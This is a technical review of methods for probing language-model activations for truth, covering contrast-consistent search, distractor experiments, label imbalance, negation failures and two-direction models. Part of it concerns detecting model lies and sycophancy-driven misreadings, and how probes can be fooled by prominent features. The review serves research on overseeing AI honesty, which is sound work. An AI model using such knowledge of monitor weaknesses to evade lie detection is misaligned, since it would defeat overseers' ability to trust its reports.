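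The "positive" text has the activation (w, 1, 3w, s) and the "negative" text has (w, −1, −3w, −s). If words and reviews are balanced, the averages are (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0, 0). Subtracting each average from its own text leaves (w, 0, 3w, s) and (w, 0, −3w, −s). The last two coordinates both reverse within each pair, so a probe can satisfy the consistency rule with either one. A probe that uses the third coordinate recovers only the word, while one that uses the fourth recovers the sentiment of the review.

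The stronger signal has an advantage in training. A probe with a weight of 1 on the third coordinate outputs about 0.95 and 0.05 on each pair, for a confidence loss of 0.002. The same weight on the fourth coordinate gives 0.73 and 0.27, for a loss of 0.072. Larger weights would bring both losses close to zero, but a probe that starts with small weights lowers its loss fastest by following the stronger signal. PCA on the pair differences picks out the third coordinate because the differences vary more along it.

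This account requires the model to represent the combination along its own direction, because a linear probe can't compute an exclusive-or from separate directions for the word and the label. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) cites evidence that models do this for arbitrary pairs of features. The requirement is more plausible because truth has the same form in this example, where "the sentiment is positive" is true only if the label matches the review's sentiment.

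### Planted words and opinions

Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment and several variations on three models that are now old. T5-11B was in the original CCS study, T5-FLAN-XXL is a version of it trained to follow instructions, and Chinchilla is a 70-billion-parameter decoder-only model from 2022. The researchers compared CCS with PCA on the pair differences and with k-means, which sorts the differences into two clusters. They trained each method from 50 random starting points.

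CCS, PCA and k-means all classified Chinchilla's activations accurately on ordinary film reviews. When the researchers added "Banana" and "Shed" to the ends of the prompts, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. PCA and k-means separated the prompts by their last word instead. Many of the CCS probes also did this, with 100% accuracy, but others did not, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

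The effect depended on the model and the data. On DBpedia, a dataset for classifying texts by topic, Chinchilla's activations varied more with the correct answer than with the added word, and PCA and k-means mostly found the correct answer. T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant than the other models, though some of its CCS probes still found the word. These exceptions fit the idea that the methods find the most prominent feature. But for PCA that idea is close to true by definition, because PCA finds the direction of greatest variation. The experiments are more informative about CCS, whose loss was designed to find something other than the most prominent feature.

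Adding "Banana" to data is artificial, so the second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After the review, it stated that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random, and ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. The results were similar on other datasets and on T5-11B. With T5-FLAN-XXL, the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a comparable effect.

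The prompt contains two sentiment words, one in Alice's opinion and one in the final label. Farquhar and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the probe may only detect whether these words are the same, which is a simpler explanation than a representation of what Alice believes. If Alice says "positive", the words match in the text labelled "positive" and differ in the one labelled "negative", and the reverse is true if she says "negative". A probe that outputs 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch therefore has zero loss, and its final answer is always Alice's, even if the model has no representation of anyone's beliefs.

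The same reading can also explain why probes succeed on ordinary film reviews. Favourable reviews mostly contain favourable words, so a probe could classify them well by detecting whether the tone of the label matches the tone of the text before it. High accuracy on film reviews is therefore weak evidence for a truth direction, whether or not the probe is trained with labels. Reviews whose tone and verdict differ, such as an admiring review of a horrifying film, would be a better test.

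It is also unclear which answer counts as correct in the Alice experiment. The final sentence is about what "I" think, and the prompt says that everyone copies Alice. A model that interpreted the prompt literally could represent "I think it is positive" as true whenever Alice had said "positive". The experiment shows that the methods can miss the sentiment of the review, but it does not clearly show that they miss what the model represents as true in that context.

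In the third experiment, Alice's opinion had to be inferred from examples. The researchers used texts from DBpedia, half of them about companies. The prompt began with three worked examples in which Alice named the topic of a text. In the modified version, Alice got the topic wrong whenever it was a company, with the explanation that she disliked capitalism. The final text omitted Alice's answer, and the contrast pair supplied the two possible answers. With this prompt, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, while CCS remained fairly accurate on other topics.

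This result is much narrower than the first two. PCA and k-means still classified companies correctly on Chinchilla, although a plot of the activations showed separate clusters for companies and other topics. T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate with either prompt, and T5-11B did poorly on other topics even with the ordinary prompt. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result on three newer models, where CCS remained accurate. The contrast pairs also ended with a statement that Alice says "Choice 1" or "Choice 2". For companies, the statement with the wrong topic is arguably true, because it matches what Alice would say.

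### The prompt and the balance of the data

In the fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues compared three prompts that a researcher might reasonably choose, without deliberately adding a distracting feature. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a misconception. The default prompt gave a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was true. The "literal" prompt added instructions to interpret the question literally and avoid common myths. The "professor" prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had received those instructions.

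On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods, especially PCA and k-means, did poorly with the default prompt and better with the other two. The differences were less systematic on the other models, and most T5-11B results were close to chance. The researchers argue that a method that detected knowledge should not depend on such instructions, and that nobody has a principled way to choose the prompt. A defender of CCS could reply that an instruction to avoid myths may change what the model computes about the answer, in which case the probe would be detecting a real change.

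Laurito and colleagues tested the three prompts on Mistral-7B with CommonClaim, another dataset that includes common misconceptions. The accuracy of CCS rose from 66% with the default prompt to 73% with the literal prompt and 76% with the professor prompt. The accuracy of PCA rose from 66% with the default prompt to 79% with either of the others. A probe trained with labels scored 81% with all three. The default prompt had evidently left the information in the activations, since labels were enough to recover it, but had made it harder for unsupervised methods to find, as the prominence explanation would predict.

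The proportion of correct answers in the training data can matter too. Burns and colleagues used data in which each answer was correct about half the time. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) reports that CCS can fail when the split is uneven, and suggests that a method that needs balanced labels isn't truly unsupervised.

The averaging step is one likely reason. If truth contributes +1 or −1 to each activation and "Yes" is correct half the time, truth has a variance of 1 among the "Yes" texts. If "Yes" is correct 90% of the time, the average contribution is 0.8, and subtracting it leaves +0.2 for most texts and −1.8 for the rest. The variance is then 0.36, so another feature can more easily become the most prominent. A researcher who doesn't know the answers can't check whether the data are balanced.

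### How much the consistency rule contributes

If CCS worked by recognising the logic of truth, it should behave differently from a method that ignores logic, such as PCA. In their fifth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues counted how often the two methods gave the same answer. Two unrelated methods that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of questions (64% where both are right and 4% where both are wrong). In every case, CCS and PCA agreed more often than this kind of calculation would predict from their accuracies. This is modest evidence by itself, since two methods that both tracked truth imperfectly would probably fail on the same difficult questions.

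Stronger evidence comes from Burns and colleagues' own results, where PCA on the pair differences was almost as accurate as CCS. Farquhar and colleagues credit this observation to Scott Emmons, who concluded that most of CCS's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs. Even the small remaining gap may arise because CCS learns where to place its threshold, while the PCA classifier always places it at zero.

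The two methods are also closer mathematically than they look. Let X and Y be the scores of the two texts in a pair along some direction. Both average zero after the means have been subtracted, so

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY],

where E stands for the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when the scores have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA maximises this variance, so it rewards both properties without mentioning probability. Laurito and colleagues use the formula to explain why CCS also tends to follow prominent features, provided that they differ within each pair.

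In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) measured what each part of the CCS loss contributes by removing the other part. They trained probes on Llama-2-7B from 30 random starting points. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Full CCS loss | Confidence loss only | Consistency loss only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
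| Spanish translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Cities | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| Film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

Removing the consistency loss lowered the probes' accuracy by at most six points, while removing the confidence loss lowered it by between 26 and 35. The confidence loss prevents a probe from answering 0.5 to everything, but accuracy did not recover when Schouten and Bloem blocked that solution in other ways. They found that the confidence loss also pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. Along a direction with almost no variation, a probe can easily satisfy the consistency rule because all its outputs are close to 0.5.

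These results undermine the original explanation for CCS's success. CCS still separated simple true statements from false ones with 99% or 100% accuracy, but it did so because the contrast pairs made truth the most prominent difference between the two texts. The rule about probabilities contributed little.

### Many probes or one feature

Burns's plan for identifying a model's beliefs assumed that only a few features would obey the consistency rule. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) tested a version of that assumption on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, two of the models in the original study. Roger trained a series of CCS probes, each with a direction perpendicular to those of all the earlier probes. Average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 probes. On UnifiedQA, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second was 91% accurate.

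Roger concluded that there are many truth-like directions and that finding the one that represents the model's beliefs might be difficult. Probes with random, untrained weights averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, partly because the labels are used to choose each probe's sign, so none can score below 50%. Roger recommends comparing CCS with random probes rather than with coin tosses.

Burns replied that the important question is whether the probes give different answers. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a great many boundaries can divide two well-separated clusters and sort the examples in the same way. In a two-dimensional example based on one in the discussion below the post, every true statement is at (1, 1) and every false one is at (−1, −1). The horizontal and vertical axes are perpendicular, yet both give the same correct answer for every statement. Burns also pointed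 out that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% removes four-fifths of the errors.

Roger also found that removing the difference-in-means direction from the activations reduced both CCS and logistic regression to about 50% accuracy. Burns took this as a sign that there may be only one truth-like feature. But removing the difference in means normally has this effect on linear probes for any binary label, however many features are involved, so the result doesn't settle whether there is only one.

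The "Banana" and Alice experiments, which came later in 2023, are better evidence on Burns's question. A probe that follows the last word and a probe that follows the review disagree on half the prompts, and both can have very low loss. So, at least in altered data, the consistency rule allows probes that differ in the way Burns cared about.

Roger also found that CCS probes were often inconsistent, despite being trained for consistency. On new examples, their loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for everything. Many probes confidently gave the same answer to both texts in a pair. Averaging the two outputs still produced the right classification most of the time. Burns responded that accuracy matters more than loss, and that a method that needs no labels can always include the questions of interest in its training data. That is a reasonable defence of CCS as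 a way to classify answers, but it gives up the idea that the probe's outputs behave like a model's degrees of belief.

### Why coherence cannot single out truth

A possible remedy is to require more logic. A probe could have to satisfy all the laws of probability, instead of just the rule for a statement and its negation. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that this would not be enough. For any statement x and any property P, such as being commonly believed,

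Pr(x and P) + Pr(not-x or not-P) = 1.

This follows because the probabilities of a proposition and its negation add up to one. Here the proposition is "x is true and commonly believed", and its negation is "x is false or not commonly believed". The same argument shows that Pr(x or P) + Pr(not-x and not-P) = 1. A probe can therefore be coherent while it tracks truth mixed with some other property. According to Levinstein and Herrmann, the remaining laws of probability would rule out some choices of P but would not come close to isolating truth.

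The identity does not show that every such mixture would pass CCS in practice. Suppose x is true but little known. A feature that means "this text is true and commonly believed" would be absent from both x, which is little known, and its negation, which is false, so it would break the consistency rule. To satisfy the identity, the feature would have to switch to the opposite condition on the negated text, much as the "Banana" probe does. A feature that means "most people believe this" is a more plausible confound, since on most familiar questions people who accept a statement also reject its negation.

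Levinstein and Herrmann also tried CCS on simple statements and their negations in LLaMA 30b, a model with 33 billion parameters. The probes had low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate, usually because they had learned to detect which sentences contained a negation.

Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to have a similar problem even with new consistency rules, because the simulated beliefs of a coherent person would obey those rules too. They also doubt Burns's assumption that there would be only a few candidate features, since a model predicting internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. But this argument is about what would be useful to a model, and their experiments don't count how many such features models have.

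When the paper appeared, the DeepMind researchers were more than 95% confident that CCS would not directly help implement alignment strategies, and about 70% confident that the same was true of unsupervised consistency methods in general. They had also tried to show that CCS could find the beliefs associated with a political stance, using statements that reflected mistaken beliefs, but got only inconsistent and inaccurate probes. Most of them still thought it 90–95% likely that CCS can find the beliefs of simulated characters. They said they would become more optimistic if, for example, someone showed that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge it simulates.

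### Removing the distraction

If a distracting feature misleads CCS by combining with the label, researchers may be able to remove that combination before training the probe. Laurito and colleagues do this with cluster normalisation. They average the two activations in each pair, group the pairs whose averages are similar, and subtract the "positive" and "negative" means separately within each group.

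In the invented example above, the two activations in a pair were (w, 1, 3w, s) and (w, −1, −3w, −s). Their average is (w, 0, 0, 0), so the clustering only separates "Banana" pairs from "Shed" pairs. In the "Banana" group, the "positive" activations are (1, 1, 3, s), with an average of (1, 1, 3, 0). Subtracting that average leaves (0, 0, 0, s). Likewise, the "negative" activations become (0, 0, 0, −s), so truth is the only thing that still differs within a pair.

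The researchers tested the method on several newer models, mainly Mistral-7B. The table gives accuracy in percent on Mistral-7B for film reviews with distracting prompts.

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random word | PCA | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
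| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68 | 69 | 85 |

Cluster normalisation helped substantially in three of the four cases, though it never matched a probe trained on labels. Alice's opinion also affected the probes less than in the DeepMind experiments. On Mistral-7B, few CCS probes tracked her opinion, even though most no longer classified the reviews well. The effect was larger on several other models, but still smaller than on Chinchilla.

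The method depends on the average of each pair containing no information about the correct answer. Laurito and colleagues say that this seems to hold in practice but needs more study. It could fail for film reviews, because both texts in a pair contain the same review, so their average may well reflect whether the review is favourable. If the clustering separated favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, every "positive" label in the favourable group would be true, and subtracting the group's average would remove truth along with the label. The procedure cannot distinguish a distraction, such as the word "Banana", from the target, which is the review's sentiment.

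Cluster normalisation also made almost no difference to the effects of the literal and professor prompts. Laurito and colleagues expected this because those prompts contain no feature that varies between questions and that clustering could remove. They state that their method does not separate a model's own knowledge from knowledge it attributes to a simulated character.

### Listing the features instead

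Schouten and Bloem instead look for all the directions that differ consistently within pairs and rank them. In one version of their method, a direction's score is −2E[XY], the consistency term in the variance formula above. Finding the highest-scoring directions is an eigenproblem, which has an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on random starting weights as it does in CCS. Each direction's eigenvalue measures how strongly it differs within pairs. One large eigenvalue suggests that the data isolate a single feature, while several large ones suggest that the pairs differ in more than one way.

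COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, has two large eigenvalues. Each item describes an event and asks which of two sentences is more likely to be its cause or effect. CCS did little better than guessing, with a median accuracy of 55%, although its best probe reached 68%. Schouten and Bloem looked at the items with the most extreme scores on the first direction and found that it separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones. For instance, after "The host served dinner to his guests", it separated guests who were gracious from guests who went hungry. The second direction gave the correct answer 70% of the time.

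This case is important because nobody added the distracting feature on purpose. The two possible answers in COPA often differ in sentiment as well as plausibility, and sentiment was the stronger feature. The interpretation of the first direction comes from reading a few extreme examples, so it is less certain than the results for "Banana". Across the study's nine datasets, CCS was least reliable where the eigenvalues were most evenly spread, which suggests that competing features explain many of its failures.

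The ranking can show that the data contain more than one candidate, but not which candidate is truth. Schouten and Bloem needed COPA's labels to recognise the second direction. On questions that people can't answer, researchers would have no such labels to help them choose from the list.

Newer label-free methods have the same weakness. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* added distracting features to GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Adding a feature related to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the feature was punctuation, and within 2 when it was grammatical tense. The paper's hypothesis is that sycophancy is more prominent to the model than the other two features.

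The same study tested whether a prompt can direct these methods to the intended feature. On LIAR, a dataset of political statements, all the methods tracked political stance more closely than factual correctness when the prompt asked for stance. But most methods labelled the data by the more prominent feature, regardless of which one the prompt requested. The pattern also appeared in methods trained on easy questions with known answers and then applied to harder ones, so having some labels did not prevent it.

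## Negation

Adding "not" to a simple factual sentence reverses its truth but changes little of its wording. A probe that detects truth should therefore work on negated sentences even if it was trained only on affirmative ones. Several early probes got more negated sentences wrong than right. The models may have had no truth direction to find, or affirmative sentences may be too narrow a training set because some other signal accompanies truth in all of them. For most of the models that researchers have examined closely, the evidence now favours the second explanation, although that doesn't make the failed probes valid detectors of truth.

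### Probes that failed on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann ran the best-known test in 2023. They rebuilt a supervised probe by Azaria and Mitchell, a small neural network with three hidden layers, and trained it on activations from three late layers of LLaMA 30b. The original probe had looked convincing because it stayed accurate on topics missing from its training data. The rebuilt probe also did fairly well on new topics, with 81% to 83% accuracy on scientific facts.

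Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the test statements, producing sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences were true. The table gives accuracy in percent for the best of ten probes at each layer.

| Test statements | Training data | Layer 60 | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Other topics, affirmative | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
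| Negated facts | Other topics, affirmative | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Negated facts | All topics, plus negated company statements | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Companies | Other topics, affirmative | 72.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Negated companies | Other topics, affirmative | 55.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
| Negated companies | All topics, plus negated facts | 56.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

When trained without negated sentences, five of the six probes did worse than guessing on them. Accuracy remained poor even when the training data included the affirmative version of every test statement and negated sentences about another topic. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but is not truth.

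One of the features they suggest is "true and contains no negation", which doesn't fit their numbers very well. A probe for that feature would call every negated sentence false and score about 50%, whereas a score of 37% requires a signal that reverses. The reversal was only partial, since a probe with 82% accuracy would have scored 18% if it had reversed every answer. The probes may have read a mixture of signals, only some of which reversed, or the reversing signal may have been harder to read in negated sentences.

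Levinstein and Herrmann's attempt to broaden the training data was also limited. For the test on negated facts, they added 550 negated company statements to about 16,000 affirmative ones, so only about 3% of the total were negated.

They also tried contrast-consistent search (CCS), pairing each statement with its negation. As the previous section mentioned, most of these probes learned to detect the negation itself. Their average outputs show how completely they did so:

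| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy (%) | Average output, affirmative | Average output, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2 | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8 | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2 | 0.389 | 0.601 |

About half of the affirmative sentences and half of the negated ones were true, so a probe for truth would have averaged around 0.5 on both. At layers 60 and 56, the probes gave nearly 1 to affirmative sentences and nearly 0 to negated ones, which satisfies the CCS loss almost perfectly. At layer 52, the probes reached a low loss in some other way, but they were no more accurate.

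Levinstein and Herrmann had subtracted the average activation of each kind of sentence. This should have prevented the problem for a linear probe, because any linear score then has the same average for both kinds. But the results in the table come from a network with a hidden layer, which can also use differences in how the two sets of activations are distributed around their averages. The hidden layer is probably not the whole explanation, because accuracy stayed close to chance with the other methods they tried. Even when a label-free probe learns to detect negation, the activations may still represent truth, only less prominently.

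### Truth and close association

Marks and Tegmark proposed that supervised probes might fail on negated sentences because models represent whether two things are closely associated, as "Beijing" and "China" are. Close association goes along with truth in sentences that say a city is in a country, but with falsehood in sentences that say it is not. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences could therefore rely on either truth or association, and if it relies mostly on association, its predictions will reverse on negated sentences.

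The explanation also predicts how plots of the activations should look. If association is more prominent than truth, the direction from false to true should be opposite for affirmative and negated sentences. If truth is more prominent, the direction should be the same for both, and if both features are prominent, the two directions should be roughly perpendicular. Marks and Tegmark saw all three patterns in LLaMA-2-13B with statements about cities and their negations. The directions were opposite in the early layers, perpendicular around layer 12, and the same in later layers. They suggest that the model first computes something like association and then a more abstract feature closer to truth.

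Model size seems to have a similar effect, since only the largest LLaMA-2 model separated "larger than" and "smaller than" statements along the same direction. Those statements contain no "not", so other changes in wording can also reverse a probe.

If this account is right, adding negated sentences to the training data should help even though they contain no new facts. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on city statements and their negations transferred better than probes trained on the affirmative statements alone, mainly because they did better on negated Spanish translations.

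Steering also improved. Using the difference-in-means direction to make the model treat false translations as true had an effect of 0.85, up from 0.77, in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.81, up from 0.58, in the 70-billion-parameter model, where 1 is a complete effect. But the steered statements were all affirmative, so this doesn't test whether the direction works on negations. The same training data also produced a difference-in-means probe with poor accuracy in the larger model, which Marks and Tegmark could not explain.

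### The two-direction model

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, gave the idea a more exact form. In their model, the activation for a statement is approximately

a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is the polarity, +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P also separates true from false, but in opposite directions for affirmative and negated statements.

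The product τp is +1 exactly when the statement would be true with any "not" removed. For example, "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so τp = (−1) × (−1) = +1, which matches the truth of "Paris is in France". For statements about cities, t_P therefore behaves like Marks and Tegmark's close association.

Among affirmative statements, the average true activation is μ + t_G + t_P and the average false one is μ − t_G − t_P. The difference in means is 2(t_G + t_P). Among negated statements it is 2(t_G − t_P). If a probe uses the direction t_G + t_P, which it would learn from affirmative statements, then the score of a true negated statement minus the score of a false one is

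2(t_G − t_P) · (t_G + t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

When t_P is longer than t_G, this is negative and the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. The angle between t_G and t_P doesn't affect the result, because the terms that contain both vectors cancel.

If the training data contain equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the t_P terms cancel when activations are averaged over the true statements and over the false ones. The averages are then μ + t_G and μ − t_G, so the difference in means is 2t_G. The angle between t_G and t_P affects this probe. Along t_G, the gap between true and false is 2(|t_G|² + t_G · t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(|t_G|² − t_G · t_P) for negated ones. When t_G and t_P are perpendicular, t_G · t_P is zero and the probe works equally well on both.

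The table shows an invented case with t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), leaving out the topic average.

| Statement | τ | p | Activation | Trained on affirmatives, (1, 2) | Trained on both, (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

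Adding a few negated sentences to the training data would barely change this. If they make up 3% of the data, the learned direction is (1, 1.88), and "Paris is not in Japan" scores about −2.8 instead of −3. In this example, the score becomes positive only when negated sentences make up more than 37.5% of the data. Levinstein and Herrmann's neural network doesn't follow this arithmetic, and its accuracy did rise above 50%. But the calculation suggests why their 550 negated statements may have been too few.

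In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) found almost exactly the predicted pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction, estimated from both polarities, scored 0.954 on negated statements about facts not in its training data. The true-minus-false differences for the two polarities had a cosine similarity of −0.415. If they are equally long, t_G and t_P are perpendicular and this cosine equals (|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²), which makes t_P about 1.6 times as long as t_G.

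Vicidomini also looked for the direction along which paired true and false statements differed most, using pairs of both polarities but no polarity labels. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. A label-free method applied to such data would therefore find t_P, the signal that reverses under negation, for the same reason that other label-free methods found "Banana" and "Shed".

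A good fit on a single topic is weak evidence for the two-direction model, because any pair of true-minus-false vectors can be written as t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P, where t_G is half their sum and t_P is half their difference. The substantial claim is that the same t_G works across topics and kinds of statement. Bürger and colleagues found the two-dimensional pattern in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. Their lie detector, built on the general direction, reached 95% accuracy on simple lies and 82% on more complex ones from realistic scenarios.

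*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) describes how the detector combines scores on two directions found in training, one for truth and one that distinguishes affirmative from negated statements. This polarity direction differs from t_P, because a statement's score on t_P indicates its polarity only if its truth value is also known.

### Capability and depth

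Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the failures on negation mainly to the model rather than the probe. In eight Llama models, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics, then tested them on negations of the same statements. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Models | Topics on which probes transferred to negations |
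|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

The kind of probe made little difference in the more capable models. Size alone doesn't explain the trend, because Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are almost equally large. Bao and colleagues conclude that only capable models represent truth consistently across negation. They also argue that a separate polarity direction adds little to a probe in such models, since the direction learned from affirmative statements gets closer to the general one as models improve.

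The threshold of 0.5 is lenient, because a probe could pass it while ranking negated statements only slightly better than chance. A more serious problem is that the test can't distinguish a model with no general truth direction from one in which t_P is longer than t_G. Qwen2.5-1.5B would fail it badly, with an AUROC of 0.079, even though its general direction works on negated statements. Llama-2-7B might have been a similar case. But Bao and colleagues also found that true and false statements were poorly separated at every layer on all topics except Spanish translations, which is some independent evidence that the model's truth signal was weak.

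They also examined each model at only one layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained probes at every layer of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and found that the result can depend on the layer. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on others like them. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, which means they scored the false statement above the true one in nearly every pair. By the middle layers, probes trained on the same affirmative statements also worked well on the negated ones.

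The researchers measured the fraction of truth-related variation in the activations that lay along t_P and t_G. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 and t_G for about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G accounted for more, and t_P's share was falling. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two directions describe a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions.

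Bao and colleagues also used layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of layer may partly explain their mixed result of four topics out of six. But the relative depth of the transition varies between models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the reversal was still nearly complete at layer 14 of 28.

Poulis and colleagues interpret the early probes as detecting surface features, mainly sentence polarity. This seems too dismissive, because every training sentence was affirmative, so polarity could not have helped a probe tell true from false. To classify new city statements almost perfectly, the probe needed information about which cities are in which countries. A better description is that the early activations carry factual information about the claim without "not", and that the effect of "not" appears in later layers. Marks and Tegmark had suggested something close to this for LLaMA-2-13B.

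A model can also represent the truth of a negated statement without using it in its answer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models, which had only the initial training on text, with versions trained further as assistants. Probes could detect whether negated statements were true almost perfectly in every model, but the answers of several base models didn't reflect this. The further training largely corrected those answers. So a model that answers questions about negated statements badly may still represent whether they are true.

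### What balanced training leaves open

Levinstein and Herrmann can still claim that their probes had not learned truth. Testing on new topics had failed to reveal this because every topic consisted of affirmative sentences. But the probes' failure on negation doesn't imply that there is no truth direction. In several other models, training on both affirmative and negated sentences yields a direction that works on both. The question remains open for LLaMA 30b because the one attempt to add negated sentences used so few of them.

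Balanced data also cancels only the signals that reverse with the property being balanced. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether t_G might itself be a mixture that includes, for example, a feature that separates true from false in opposite directions in English and French. Training on affirmative and negated English sentences would leave that feature in place, and the probe might then fail on French text. Bürger replied that he couldn't rule this out, because nobody can test every change in the data. However, t_G was learned from simple statements on a few topics and also worked on new topics, new kinds of statement, realistic scenarios and sentences with different final punctuation, which is evidence against such a mixture.

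Researchers now use such directions to study what models have learned. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fitted one to Qwen3-32B using statements about cities and Spanish translations, together with their negations. They then trained copies of the model on invented documents that gave different accounts of why people use AI. On the truth direction, each copy scored the account it was trained on as more true than the others. *Social Priors* also scores negated versions of the claims and reports that the effect is robust to negation. A direction that tracked a claim but ignored the "not" would probably have failed this check.

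Poulis and colleagues found other limits unrelated to polarity. When they put the question "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for simple facts were almost perpendicular to those for the bare statements. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. An irrelevant opening sentence, such as "Green table running bright", also changed the directions, but by less than the question format did.

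Harder statements caused a different kind of failure. The probes' accuracy dropped when the model had to count how many of three cities were in a given country, and it fell only slightly further with longer lists. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic scored below 0.65 on three-step arithmetic. When the prompt asked whether the sum was correct, even a probe trained on three-step sums reached only 0.59. Broader training data can stop a probe from relying on a signal that reverses, but it can't help much when the activations contain so little linear information about the right answer. The four models in this study had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and the probes read only the final token, so larger models or other token positions may contain more of this information.

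## Probable text and familiar phrasing

In ordinary text, truth and probability tend to go together. A language model gives "The city of Paris is in France" a much higher probability than "The city of Paris is in Japan", so a probe that appears to detect truth may only detect how expected the text is. "Expected" can mean several things, however, and an experiment that rules out one of them may leave the others open:

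- Token frequency is how often a word or part of a word occurs in the training data, whatever the context. "China" is more frequent than "Bhutan".
- The probability of the last word depends on what comes before it. "Bhutan" is rare in general but probable after "The city of Thimphu is in".
- The probability of the whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, so an unusual city name lowers it even if the sentence is true.
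- Resemblance to the probe's training phrasing doesn't depend on the model's predictions at all. A probe trained on "The city of Paris is in France" might fail on "France is home to the city of Paris", although both are ordinary English.

In datasets with a fixed template, the probability of a statement's last word is hard to separate from the probability of the whole statement. A true and a false statement about the same city differ only in the country named at the end, so the one with the more probable last word usually has the higher probability overall.

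### Where truth and probability disagree

Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between the truth of their statements and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to them. It was positive for affirmative statements and negative for negated ones. The last column of the table estimates the AUROC of a probe that read only log probability. The estimate assumes equal numbers of true and false statements, whose log probabilities form two bell curves of equal width. A correlation of r then puts the means of the curves d = 2r/√(1 − r²) standard deviations apart, and the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

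| Statements | Correlation of truth with log probability | Estimated AUROC from probability alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 | above 0.99 |
| Negated cities | −0.63 | 0.13 |
| Negated Spanish translations | −0.89 | 0.003 |

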